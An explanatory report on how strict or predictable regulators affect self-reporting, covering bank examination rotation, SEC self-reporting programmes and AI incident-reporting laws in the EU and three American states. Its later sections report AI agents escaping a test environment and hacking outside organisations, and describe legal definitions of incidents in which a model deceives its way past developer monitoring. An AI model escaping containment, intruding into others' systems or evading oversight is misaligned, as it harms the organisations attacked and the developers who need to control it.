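An American bank gets its charter (its licence to operate) from either the federal government or a state. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency. That agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the FDIC, which insures deposits. Since 1991 federal law has required an on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. A 1994 law, the Riegle Act, aimed to spare banks separate state and federal examinations in the same year. Federal agencies then began accepting state examinations in place of every other one of their own.

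Each examination ends in a confidential rating called CAMELS, which stands for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A bad rating can raise a bank's insurance premium, block a merger or keep the bank out of government programmes.

Comparing different banks' ratings would reveal little about the examiners, because banks can choose their regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, became a thrift in 2007 after its previous regulators had looked more closely at its property appraisals and risky loans. If weak banks seek out a lenient regulator, that regulator may give worse ratings on average than a strict one. Under the rotation, a set schedule determines who examines a bank next. The bank's condition may change between visits, but there is no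 reason to expect it to be worse whenever the federal examiners' turn comes.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this schedule to estimate

Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + gₜ + βFᵢₜ + eᵢₜ,

where Yᵢₜ is the rating of bank i in quarter t, aᵢ is that bank's usual level, gₜ captures whatever affects all banks in the quarter, and eᵢₜ is the remaining variation. F is 1 if federal examiners led the examination and 0 if state examiners did, so β is the average difference between the two for the same bank. The data cover 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Nearly all were fairly small, and all had a rating of 1 or 2 at the previous examination, because banks with worse ratings leave the rotation.

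### How much stricter the federal examiners were

Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did, about a third of how much a typical bank's rating varied over time. The gap was largest for management (0.119 points), where examiners rely most on judgement, but it was still 0.074 points for capital, which is much easier to measure.

Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the 5,946 downgrades, and state examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades. A bank's rating therefore tended to worsen after a federal visit and partly recover after the next state visit. Agarwal and colleagues say federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, although the downgrade counts give a ratio of only 1.6. The ratio was 2.7 at banks that alternated between state and Federal Reserve examiners, 1.5 at those that alternated between state and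 FDIC examiners, and 2.2 for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse.

### How banks adjusted

Banks also changed what they reported. They must file a call report, a detailed statement of their finances, every quarter. The table compares the reports that the same banks filed after federal examinations with those they filed after state examinations.

| Measure | Average | Difference after a federal examination |
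|---|---|---|
| Core capital, % of risk-weighted assets | 16.09 | +0.07 |
| Non-performing loans, % of all loans | 1.16 | +0.04 |
| Delinquent loans, % of all loans | 2.66 | +0.04 |
| Return on assets, % | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Expenses, % of net operating revenue | 67.08 | +0.32 |
| Loan growth, % | 2.96 | No clear difference |

After a federal examination, banks reported about 3 per cent more non-performing loans, meaning loans that are at least 90 days overdue or on which the bank no longer counts interest as income. An examination does not usually cause borrowers to fall behind, so much of the increase probably consists of loans that the bank should already have reported as non-performing.

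Expenses, profits and non-performing loans started to adjust in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, though capital showed little sign of adjusting. Banks seem to have begun admitting more bad loans when they knew a strict examiner was coming. Agarwal and colleagues call these early changes window-dressing, although the word usually means making accounts look better than they are.

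### What went with a wider gap

Some state regulators were more lenient than others. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40 per cent wider in states whose bank-failure rate was one standard deviation higher. It was also wider where the FDIC had to sell failed banks' assets at steeper discounts, and where banks had repaid less of the government money they received in the financial crisis.

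These comparisons between states cannot show that leniency caused failures, since a weak local economy could cause both. The evidence from individual banks is somewhat better. A bank whose federal ratings had been worse than its state ratings was more likely to fall to a 4 or 5 later. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap raised that likelihood by 40 per cent, even after Agarwal and colleagues allowed for the bank's past ratings and for how much its examiners disagreed in either direction. They interpret the gap as a sign that officials had acted too late.

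They also studied how state-chartered banks' results changed after the rotation began. Until then, federal examiners had taken part in every cycle. In the first two years of the rotation, state-chartered banks' ratings improved by 0.081 points relative to similar national banks and thrifts, which had no such change in supervision. The state-chartered banks' reported non-performing loans fell by 0.15 percentage points. The banks may have become healthier, but we would also expect these results if they had come under less pressure to report bad loans.

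This evidence does not fully separate the harm caused by alternating examiners from the harm caused by leniency. A bank that saw only lenient examiners might do worse than one that saw them every other time. But alternation does some harm of its own, because state examiners can reverse a federal downgrade before the bank has fixed the problem. A bank's accounts may also change with its examiner, and investors cannot easily adjust for this because the public does not know each bank's examination schedule.

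Local economic conditions explained more of the leniency than anything else the study examined. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap widened by about half, which suggests that state officials were trying to protect local jobs and lending. Examiners also tended to be more lenient in states that spent less on training them, though Agarwal and colleagues (2014) wrote in their abstract that resources mattered only "to some extent". They found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of later jobs at banks, and examiners in the more lenient states were less likely to move to the financial industry.

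### The state regulators' objections

An early draft angered state officials. In a letter to the researchers, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012) objected that state and federal agencies share information throughout the examination cycle, whichever agency leads. They settle the rating together in joint examinations. Esther George, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, made a similar point in Rehm's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, saying the distinction came down to whose letterhead was on the report.

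This objection is weaker than it first seems. If state and federal examiners consult each other, their ratings should converge, so the study would understate how differently they would have acted alone. The results also hold without the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which the two usually examine together.

California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, argued that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between examinations. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, replied that such changes should not run in the same direction for 15 years. Haraf also noted that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System. Seru answered that the work needed someone with access to the confidential ratings, and that the Fed had not influenced the conclusions.

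The CSBS had a stronger argument when it rejected the assumption that the harsher rating must be correct. Federal examiners might have been too strict, and the later failures are only indirect evidence that they were not. The CSBS also pointed out that the FDIC was more likely than the states both to downgrade and to upgrade banks in the draft. In the 2013 version, the FDIC made only 46 per cent of upgrades at the banks it shared with the states. The finding that federal examiners downgrade more remained after the revision, but the finding that state examiners undo those downgrades is less certain.

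Other researchers have since built on the result. *Supervising Failing banks* (2026) assumes that state examiners are more lenient and uses the rotation to study the effects of stricter supervision during the 2008 crisis. This suggests that other researchers accept the result, but it is not an independent replication.

### Whether strict supervisors make accounts more truthful

A bank that has misreported its finances may have to file a corrected call report, known as a restatement. Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, tested whether strict regulators were more likely to force such corrections. They studied American commercial banks from 2001 to 2010 and concentrated on errors that had made a bank's capital look larger than it was. To measure strictness, they compared the ratings that state regulators gave with federal ratings of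 the same banks, according to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*

Banks with stricter state regulators were significantly more likely to restate their accounts and to report lower income. The effect was strongest for banks with riskier assets and in the run-up to a downturn. It grew and became statistically significant in 2007, as the housing market began to fail, and weakened after 2008, probably because lenient regulators had also started examining banks more closely. Costello and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that strict regulators tolerate misleading accounts for fear of starting a panic.

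More restatements could also mean that banks in strict states made more mistakes. The schedule does not rule this out, because this study compares banks under different state regulators, who were not assigned by rotation. But this would not easily explain the timing unless banks in strict states also began making more errors just before the crisis. *Financial statements and reality*, an older article on call reports, supports the view that examiners uncover existing errors. It found that banks with new or emerging difficulties often understated them significantly, and that examinations played a large part in correcting the accounts.

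### Mandatory reports and voluntary disclosure

Neither study measures voluntary disclosure. A bank must file its call report every quarter and knows that examiners will later check the figures against its records, whereas a company can choose whether to confess misconduct to the securities regulator. The studies show that strict officials can improve the quality of mandatory reports, but not whether strictness makes firms disclose more or less when disclosure is optional.

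Agarwal and colleagues came closest to this question when they considered whether the two regulators might work like a good cop and a bad cop, with banks confiding in state examiners because they feared the federal ones. They thought this unlikely because the supervision experts they consulted knew of no extra information that banks had disclosed because of the difference, and because banks had dealt with both kinds of regulator before the rotation began.

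Banks also know roughly when the rotation will bring the stricter examiners, so a harsh rating from them is seldom the kind of unexpected sanction that worries AI developers. In the earlier worked example, disclosing a fault cost the developer $11 million on average. If officials had a 20 per cent chance of finding hidden faults in strict years and a 10 per cent chance in lenient years, silence would cost an average of $20 million in strict years and $10 million in lenient ones. The developer would report in strict years and keep quiet in lenient ones, unless it expected the fault to last until the strict officials returned. Predictable alternation could therefore affect when firms disclose without making them distrust the government.

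Unexpected strictness may affect banks differently from strictness they can anticipate. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) predicted ratings from banks' observable condition, which explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation, and treated departures from the prediction as unexpected. They found that some examiners were persistently stricter than others. Banks lent less, grew more slowly and held more capital after unexpectedly strict ratings, and tended to take more risk after unexpectedly lenient ones. Agarwal and colleagues had found no change in loan growth under federal examiners. Perhaps banks can prepare for a strict examiner when they know one is coming, but the two studies measure strictness too differently to be sure.

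### The 2026 revision of the ratings

Regulators are now trying to narrow examiners' discretion. In American Banker's *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate*, a commentator named Tahyar argued that examiners must be able to use judgement, but that it "needs to be anchored to something empirical." The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which sets common standards for federal and state bank examiners, proposed a revision of the CAMELS rating system in May 2026 and completed it on 4 December. The revision, which FFIEC (2026) describes as the first comprehensive one in 30 years, keeps the six components but ties the ratings more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's finances.

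Banks wanted the proposal to go further, with tighter limits on downgrades and possibly an end to separate management ratings, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*. Examiners differed most over management, so giving it less weight should make ratings more consistent, but it could also make them less useful. Rossi (2026) objected in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that the proposal would reduce scrutiny of management and cause regulators to miss clear signs of trouble.

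New wording may not make examiners agree either. Banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the proposed CAMELS rule left "material financial risk" legally ambiguous, according to *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026). Federal and state examiners disagreed even about capital, where they had figures to work from.

The council can only recommend the new system, so each agency has to adopt it separately. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, expects to publish its own proposal shortly and will use the old ratings until it adopts a change, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). National banks are not part of the rotation, but if the Federal Reserve or the FDIC switches before a state does, a state-chartered bank could temporarily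 face examiners who apply different rules as well as differing in strictness.

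## Self-reporting to the American securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has twice published offers stating what firms would pay if they reported their own violations by a set date. It invited cryptocurrency firms to come in and talk, however, without settling what would happen to those that did.

### The municipal bond initiative of 2014

American states, cities and school districts borrow by selling bonds, usually through an underwriter. This is a bank or broker that buys the bonds and resells them to investors. Under an SEC rule, the underwriter must establish before buying the bonds that the borrower (the issuer) has agreed to publish financial information every year. The offering document must disclose any material failure to do so in the previous five years. *A Little Help from Our Friends* (White, 2019) cites a report that more than 56 per cent of issuers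 and similar borrowers missed at least one year's filing between 2005 and 2009, and that 19 per cent filed nothing.

Congress has barred the SEC from regulating municipal issuers directly, but the agency could use the antifraud laws to punish an issuer that missed its filings and then falsely told investors it was up to date. On 10 March 2014 the SEC's enforcement division announced the Municipalities Continuing Disclosure Cooperation Initiative, its first self-reporting programme since 1975.

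The Government Finance Officers Association, which represents officials who issue bonds, set out the terms for its members in *The SEC MCDC Initiative and Issuers*. An issuer that reported its false statements would pay no penalty. It would have to catch up on its filings, adopt written procedures and training within 180 days, and disclose the settlement in its offering documents for five years. An underwriter would pay $20,000 for each affected offering of up to $30 million and $60,000 for each larger one, capped at $500,000 in total. It would also have to hire an independent consultant. The SEC kept the right to pursue individual officials, even at an issuer that had come forward.

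The original deadline was 10 September 2014. In June the GFOA and other industry groups asked for more time, and in July the SEC (2014) gave issuers until 1 December. It also lowered the maximum penalty to $250,000 for medium-sized underwriters and $100,000 for small ones.

The enforcement staff could only promise to recommend these terms to the SEC's commissioners. The commissioners were free to refuse, but they kept to the terms. The first 36 underwriters to settle paid between $40,000 and $500,000 each (SEC, 2015). By August 2016 the SEC had brought cases against 72 underwriters, which together handled 96 per cent of the market, and against 72 issuers and other borrowers (SEC, 2016).

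ThinkAdvisor (2014) reported that firms that did not self-report would face steeper sanctions, but the SEC published no scale for them. One case suggests that the difference could be modest. In *Muni Bond Issuer and Underwriter Charged With Disclosure Failures* (2017), the SEC announced a $150,000 penalty for O'Connor & Company, an underwriter that had not reported false statements in five offerings by a public authority in Beaumont, California. The offerings totaled a little over $32 million, so the published rate for a firm that self-reported would probably have been $100,000. The authority had not self-reported either, and it paid no penalty, although its executive director paid $37,500 and accepted a ban from future bond offerings.

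If O'Connor had known these figures in advance and cared only about penalties, reporting would have saved it money only if the SEC had more than a two-in-three chance of catching it. Underwriters that made up almost the whole market still came forward. They had reason to think their chances of being caught were high, because somebody else could report the same bond.

### Why firms reported too much

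Both the issuer and the underwriter were responsible for a false statement in an offering document, and either could report it. If one did, the other would face the harsher terms. Each party's chance of being found out, p in the worked model's condition for disclosure (r + qS < pD), therefore depended on whether the other was about to report. In a GFOA survey cited by White, 39 per cent of respondents said an underwriter had reported them to the SEC. The law firm Chapman and Cutler noted in 2016 that the SEC was contacting issuers that had not reported themselves but had been named by their underwriters.

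The cap on penalties gave underwriters a further reason to report. A large underwriter with only large offerings would pay $60,000 for each of the first eight it reported, $20,000 for the ninth, and nothing for any more. A small underwriter would reach its cap with five small offerings. Of the first 36 underwriters to settle, 24 paid one of the three maximum penalties ($100,000, $250,000 or $500,000), so most of them could probably have reported more offerings for free.

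The SEC also declined to define which misstatements were material, meaning important enough to matter to an investor. The National Association of Bond Lawyers surveyed 220 lawyers, and about 93 per cent said their clients had reported some or many misstatements that were not material (Bond Case Briefs, *Key Firms Still Absent From Settlements as NABL Surveys MCDC Aspects*, 2015). About 45 per cent said clients had felt obliged to report whatever their underwriters had reported, material or not. These lawyers were judging their own clients' lapses, so they may have been too ready to call them trivial. When an audience member made the same complaint in 2014, Andrew Ceresney, the SEC's enforcement director, disagreed and said his staff had found material violations (Bond Case Briefs, 2014). An SEC official later said that staff decided which violations were material before calling an issuer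 about a settlement (Bond Case Briefs, 2016).

White puts the number of self-reports at 1,000 or more. Some must have been duplicates from issuers and underwriters, and one underwriter's report could cover many bonds. Even so, the SEC charged only 72 issuers and other borrowers, which is consistent with the claim that many of the reports were unimportant.

Small issuers had the most trouble with the process. In a 2016 debate covered by The Bond Buyer, a trade newspaper, one speaker described a school district whose finance director also drove the school bus. Such an official could hardly check five years of bond documents, or judge whether a late filing was material, without paying a lawyer. Ben Watkins, Florida's director of bond finance, said a GFOA study had found an average out-of-pocket cost of $7,000 to $10,000 per issuer, and called the programme "misguided, coercive, punitive". Michael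 Decker, who spoke for the securities industry, said it had cost issuers and underwriters "many hundreds of millions of dollars" over a problem that had not lost investors any money. His figure looks high for issuers alone. About 7,500 governments sold bonds in 2017, and if that many had each spent $10,000, the total would be $75 million.

The programme does seem to have improved issuers' later disclosures. Issuers submitted about 72,000 financial filings to the market's public database in 2012 and more than 101,000 in 2014. White notes that some of the 2014 filings were overdue ones from earlier, and that the number of bonds subject to the rule may have grown. But issuers still submitted between 96,000 and 102,000 filings a year from 2015 to 2018. In a survey of more than 200 municipal bond analysts, respondents agreed that disclosure had improved dramatically, although only 25 per cent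 were satisfied with it (Bond Case Briefs' *MCDC Has Improved Disclosure But Issues Remain* (2016)). The head of the analysts' federation gave the database itself much of the credit.

### The share class initiative of 2018

Mutual funds often sell the same portfolio in several share classes with different fees. Some classes carry a 12b-1 fee, a recurring charge that the fund pays from its assets to whoever sold the shares. Many investment advisers had put clients into these classes when cheaper ones were available, and had collected the fee without properly telling the clients. The SEC had been bringing cases over this since at least 2013, with penalties from $25,000 to more than $1.1 million, according to Mondaq. In 2016, its examiners issued a public warning.

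On 12 February 2018 the enforcement division offered to recommend no penalty for advisers that reported themselves by 12 June. They would have to return the fees to clients with interest, correct their disclosures and accept a formal censure. As in the EPA's Audit Policy, firms gave up what they had gained from the violation but avoided a penalty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained that advisers the division had already contacted about the fees could not take part, but those undergoing a routine examination could. Eligible advisers that did not report themselves risked larger penalties than firms had paid in earlier cases, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Settles Charges with 79 Self-Reporting Advisers in Share Class Selection Disclosure* (2019).

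The SEC (2019) announced the first 79 settlements the following March, with more than $125 million going back to clients. Another 16 advisers settled in September and two more in April 2020. None of the 97 paid a penalty. The SEC (2020) also described what happened to three firms that had missed the deadline.

| Adviser | When it reported | Fees and interest | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 97 participants | By the deadline | Varied | None |
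| Cozad Asset Management | In the months after the deadline | Over $400,000 | $10,000 |
| BPU Investment Management | Never | $692,107 | $235,000 |
| Mid Atlantic Financial Management | Never | $1,027,002 | $300,000 |

An adviser that reported still had to repay everything, and repayment was usually most of what it paid. Suppose Mid Atlantic would have repaid the same $1,027,002 if it had come forward. If it stayed silent, it would pay $1,327,002, but only if the SEC caught it. On these figures, reporting was cheaper on average only if the chance of being caught was above 77 per cent. For BPU the threshold was 75 per cent.

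Advisers evidently had other reasons to report. They could not know that the penalties for not reporting would be this small, and an adviser can lose clients over a public fraud case. Many may also have thought the SEC was very likely to catch them, since its examiners had been looking for these fees for years and could see them in an adviser's records. An adviser already under examination had little to lose by reporting. The initiative would probably have drawn fewer reports if the violation had been harder to detect.

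### The invitation to the crypto industry

An exchange that lets people trade securities has to register with the SEC. For years the agency and the crypto industry disagreed about which digital tokens counted as securities. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, held that existing law covered most of the industry and told firms to come in and talk. The SEC did not publish a list of which tokens needed registration, set a deadline, or say how it would treat a firm that turned out to have been breaking the law.

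In 2021 Coinbase, the largest crypto exchange in the United States, asked the SEC about a planned product that would pay customers interest for lending out their tokens. The agency threatened to sue and Coinbase dropped the product, while other companies went on offering similar ones. Fortune (2021) wrote that Coinbase's executives had asked for permission and "got punished for it".

Coinbase nevertheless went back to the SEC and, by its own account, met the agency more than 30 times in nine months to discuss how it might register (Roberts (2023)). It shared data, files and details of its business practices and products, according to Pirate Wires (2023). Coinbase says that SEC staff gave it almost no feedback, promised some for January 2023, then cancelled the meeting the day before and told the company they were returning to an enforcement investigation. On 9 March Paul Grewal, its chief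 legal officer, complained in written testimony to Congress of "sporadic and ambiguous enforcement actions based on decades-old rules" (Grewal (2023)). On 22 March Coinbase disclosed that it had received a Wells notice, the letter in which SEC staff tell a company that they plan to recommend charges.

Coinbase argued that the SEC's legal threat punished transparency. The SEC had reviewed Coinbase's business before the company sold shares to the public in 2021, and Coinbase complained that the agency was now undermining that process (Forkast, *Coinbase says SEC’s legal threats punish transparency, undermine public listing process*). The SEC replied that neither a review of a share offering nor a series of meetings gave a company immunity. In June 2023 it sued Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange and for selling securities through its staking service, in which customers earn rewards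 for committing tokens to help run a blockchain. In December it refused Coinbase's petition for new crypto rules. Gensler supported the refusal and added that "meaningful engagement with the SEC is always welcome" (Fortune (2023)).

The SEC had a reasonable legal position. If a company could stop an investigation by asking for meetings, every company under investigation would ask for them. The notice was also not wholly unexpected, since Coinbase had disclosed in summer 2022 that it was under investigation. *Coinbase's Wells Notice Is Business as Usual for the SEC*, by a lawyer at the firm Bracewell, described the notice as routine. In March 2024 the judge let most of the SEC's case go ahead.

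There is also little evidence that Coinbase harmed itself by what it said in the meetings. Its exchange was open to the public, so officials could see which tokens it listed without being told. The company's better complaint was that it had no way to comply. The Block's *Coinbase accuses the SEC of trying to destroy the crypto industry* (2024) reports that Coinbase's lawyers called this a "Catch-22", saying the agency told firms to follow the law while suing them and refusing to explain how they could. An appeals court partly agreed in January 2025, ruling that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal to write rules, though it did not order the agency to write any.

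On 27 February 2025, a month after the change of administration, the SEC dropped the lawsuit. It said the decision would help it reform its approach to crypto and did not reflect a view on the merits of the case. No court or statute had changed the law in the meantime. The exchange Kraken had agreed in February 2023 to pay $30 million to settle charges over its own staking service. A crypto firm comparing the two cases could conclude that it is better to fight and wait for the next election than to settle early.

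Coinbase kept talking to regulators after the threat of 2021. It held its 30 meetings after that threat, and in May 2025 it said it was cooperating with another SEC investigation, into how it had counted its users (Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says It’s Cooperating With SEC on User Metrics Probe* (2025)). By then the agency had new leaders who were friendlier to the industry, and a company under investigation has strong reasons to cooperate anyway. Coinbase's behaviour also cannot show whether smaller firms, which could not afford years of litigation, decided never to approach the SEC.

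### Whether cooperation credit pays

Most companies that report their own violations to the SEC do so outside any special programme. Since 2001 the agency has said it will consider whether a company policed itself, reported the violation, fixed the problem and cooperated, but it has not said how much weight it gives each factor. In 2010 it added formal agreements under which it could promise credit to people and companies that helped with an investigation.

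In *SEC Enforcement: Does Forthright Disclosure and Cooperation Really Matter?* (2012), the accounting researcher Rebecca Files studied companies that had corrected their published accounts and compared how the SEC treated those that cooperated and those that did not. Cooperative companies were more likely to be sanctioned, perhaps because their help made it easier for the SEC to build a case, but those that were sanctioned paid smaller penalties. In the disclosure formula, cooperation raised q, the chance of a sanction, and lowered S, its severity. Whether a company gains depends on which effect is larger in its case, and a company that mainly fears a public charge could lose by helping even if the fine is small.

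Her comparison leaves out companies that found a problem and told nobody. They do not appear in such data unless somebody catches them, whereas a company that corrects its accounts has already made the problem public, so the SEC may well investigate no matter what it does next. The same gap makes it hard to tell from enforcement records whether the 2010 programme brought more firms forward. A rise in the number of cases with cooperation credit could mean that more companies confessed, or that officials were giving credit more often to companies they had already caught.

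### How fast is fast enough

The Justice Department, which brings criminal cases against companies, has tried to make its own rewards more certain. In May 2025 its criminal division said prosecutors would not charge a company that voluntarily and promptly reported its own misconduct, cooperated fully and put things right, provided there were no aggravating circumstances. The company would still have to give up its profits from the misconduct. In March 2026 the department issued its first corporate enforcement policy for all its divisions, which also offered credit for prompt disclosure.

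Gaskin (2026), in *What the Enforcement Record Says About 'Timely' Disclosure*, examined nearly two dozen cases from the past decade to see what "timely" had meant in practice. Nine companies had received credit for timely disclosure, but the documents gave a measurable period in only two of those cases. One company had reported within three months of identifying possible misconduct and within hours of confirming it. In the other case, the board notified the government within two weeks of learning of the problem. These periods start from different events, and none of the nine documents defined when the period begins or how long a delay would have disqualified the company from credit.

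The cases in which companies failed to earn credit for self-reporting are easier to interpret. Albemarle, a chemicals company, waited more than nine months to report misconduct it had confirmed in one country, and prosecutors judged that report too late. Several other companies came forward after someone else had already disclosed the alleged misconduct. A former employee of a spirits company copied American and Indian officials into an email about it before the company reported, and the company paid $19.6 million. The German software company SAP came forward only after press reports. Walmart reported misconduct in Brazil, China and India that the government did not yet know about, but received no credit for voluntary disclosure because officials were already investigating related conduct in Mexico.

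Some of this vagueness has a purpose. A company needs longer to understand bribery across several countries than a missing form, and a fixed time limit might encourage companies to wait until just before it expired. But a company that has just found a problem cannot tell whether it has weeks or months to report it, or whether an employee has already done so. One defence lawyer told Gaskin that prosecutors want companies to disclose all relevant facts and to do so very early, two demands that are hard to meet together. The EPA's Audit Policy avoided much of this difficulty by giving firms 21 days from discovery to disclose a violation.

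### What published terms and a deadline each contribute

Published terms let a firm work out what a report will cost before it reports, and let others check whether officials kept their word. Anyone could compare the 36 penalties that the SEC listed in 2015 with the amounts it had announced, and an adviser deciding whether to report in 2018 could see that the agency had honoured a similar offer. A firm in Coinbase's position could make no such check, because the SEC had stated no terms that it could keep or break. If the firm received a sanction it thought unfair, it could not point to a broken promise.

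With a deadline, firms can't wait to see whether anyone else finds out. In the municipal programme, it also made issuers and underwriters decide at about the same time, each afraid that the other would report. This brought in many reports but lowered their quality, since firms with little time and no definition of "material" reported anything that might count. The share class programme drew no similar complaint, probably because an adviser could tell fairly easily whether it had collected an undisclosed fee. Cozad's small penalty suggests that a deadline can work without being harsh.

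Deadlines also limit how long officials must keep a promise. The SEC ended each programme in a little over two years, under the chair who launched it. Coinbase's talks and lawsuit lasted into a new administration, which reversed the agency's position. A deadline without terms, like the 90 minutes that officials reportedly gave Anthropic in June 2026, is much less useful to a firm.

The SEC could set its terms in advance because it already knew what the violation was, had punished it before, and could work out a suitable penalty. Its dispute with Coinbase was about whether the company had broken the law, and a promise of fixed penalties would not have resolved that. Regulators could probably make AI developers a similar offer for familiar violations, such as failing to report a known type of incident on time. They would find it much harder to set penalties in advance for a dangerous ability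 that nobody has seen before.

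## AI reporting duties written into law in Europe and the American states

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain dangers and accidents. A developer can read in advance what it must report, how quickly, and how large the penalty for not reporting could be. The laws contain much less about how officials may treat a developer that obeys them.

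### The European duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every such provider must keep certain information for the authorities and for businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. They must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing such a model, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

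These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In July 2025 it published a voluntary Code of Practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, which providers could follow to show they were complying. The Code turns "undue delay" into deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

The Commission also promised that its AI Office, which supervises these models, would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. The office would help them comply and would not accuse them of breaking the Act. The Commission would enforce the rules with fines from August 2026. Companies that did not sign the Code could expect more requests for information.

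Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the Code's signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, though it and Meta still had to obey the Act.

Providers had good reason to believe the promise, because the Commission could not fine them under these rules until August 2026. In the year before that, the AI Office collected information and held technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as its "first tool of choice". The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. It does not rule out acting later on something a provider revealed in a dialogue,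 so a company that admitted a weakness in spring 2026 had to trust officials not to act on the admission after August.

European legislators have since amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change the date when enforcement began for general-purpose models.

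### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The office had few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

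Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their duties to manage large-scale risks. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Anthropic case concerned the three intrusions the company had disclosed in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies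 had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but officials found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

The Commission had told companies when its formal powers would begin and that it would use them if informal exchanges fell short, so the inquiry was foreseeable. A request for information is not a penalty, and nobody has reported a fine or a recall under these rules. Still, both companies faced a formal inquiry even though they had signed the Code and volunteered documents. Anthropic had also published its own incidents three days before the powers took effect. Another developer might conclude that its lawyers should check such a disclosure more carefully.

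The companies may not have been required to report these incidents to the Commission. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the AI Office relies on voluntary disclosure to learn of accidents during testing, when several of the most serious incidents of 2026 took place. Otherwise, developers have a reporting duty that some of them did not know about. Neither the companies nor the Commission can be sure until a court decides.

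### What the three states require

California's law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and all three define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

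- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

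A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

The laws differ more in their procedures. The New York column follows the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

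| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days from "discovering" the incident | 72 hours from a "determination", or from facts that support a "reasonable belief" | 72 hours from facts that support a "reasonable belief" |
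| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protects employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bars officials from using the report against the developer | No | No | No |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, each state requires the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Every frontier developer has to report, but the penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company that conceals an incident would pay no penalty under these laws.

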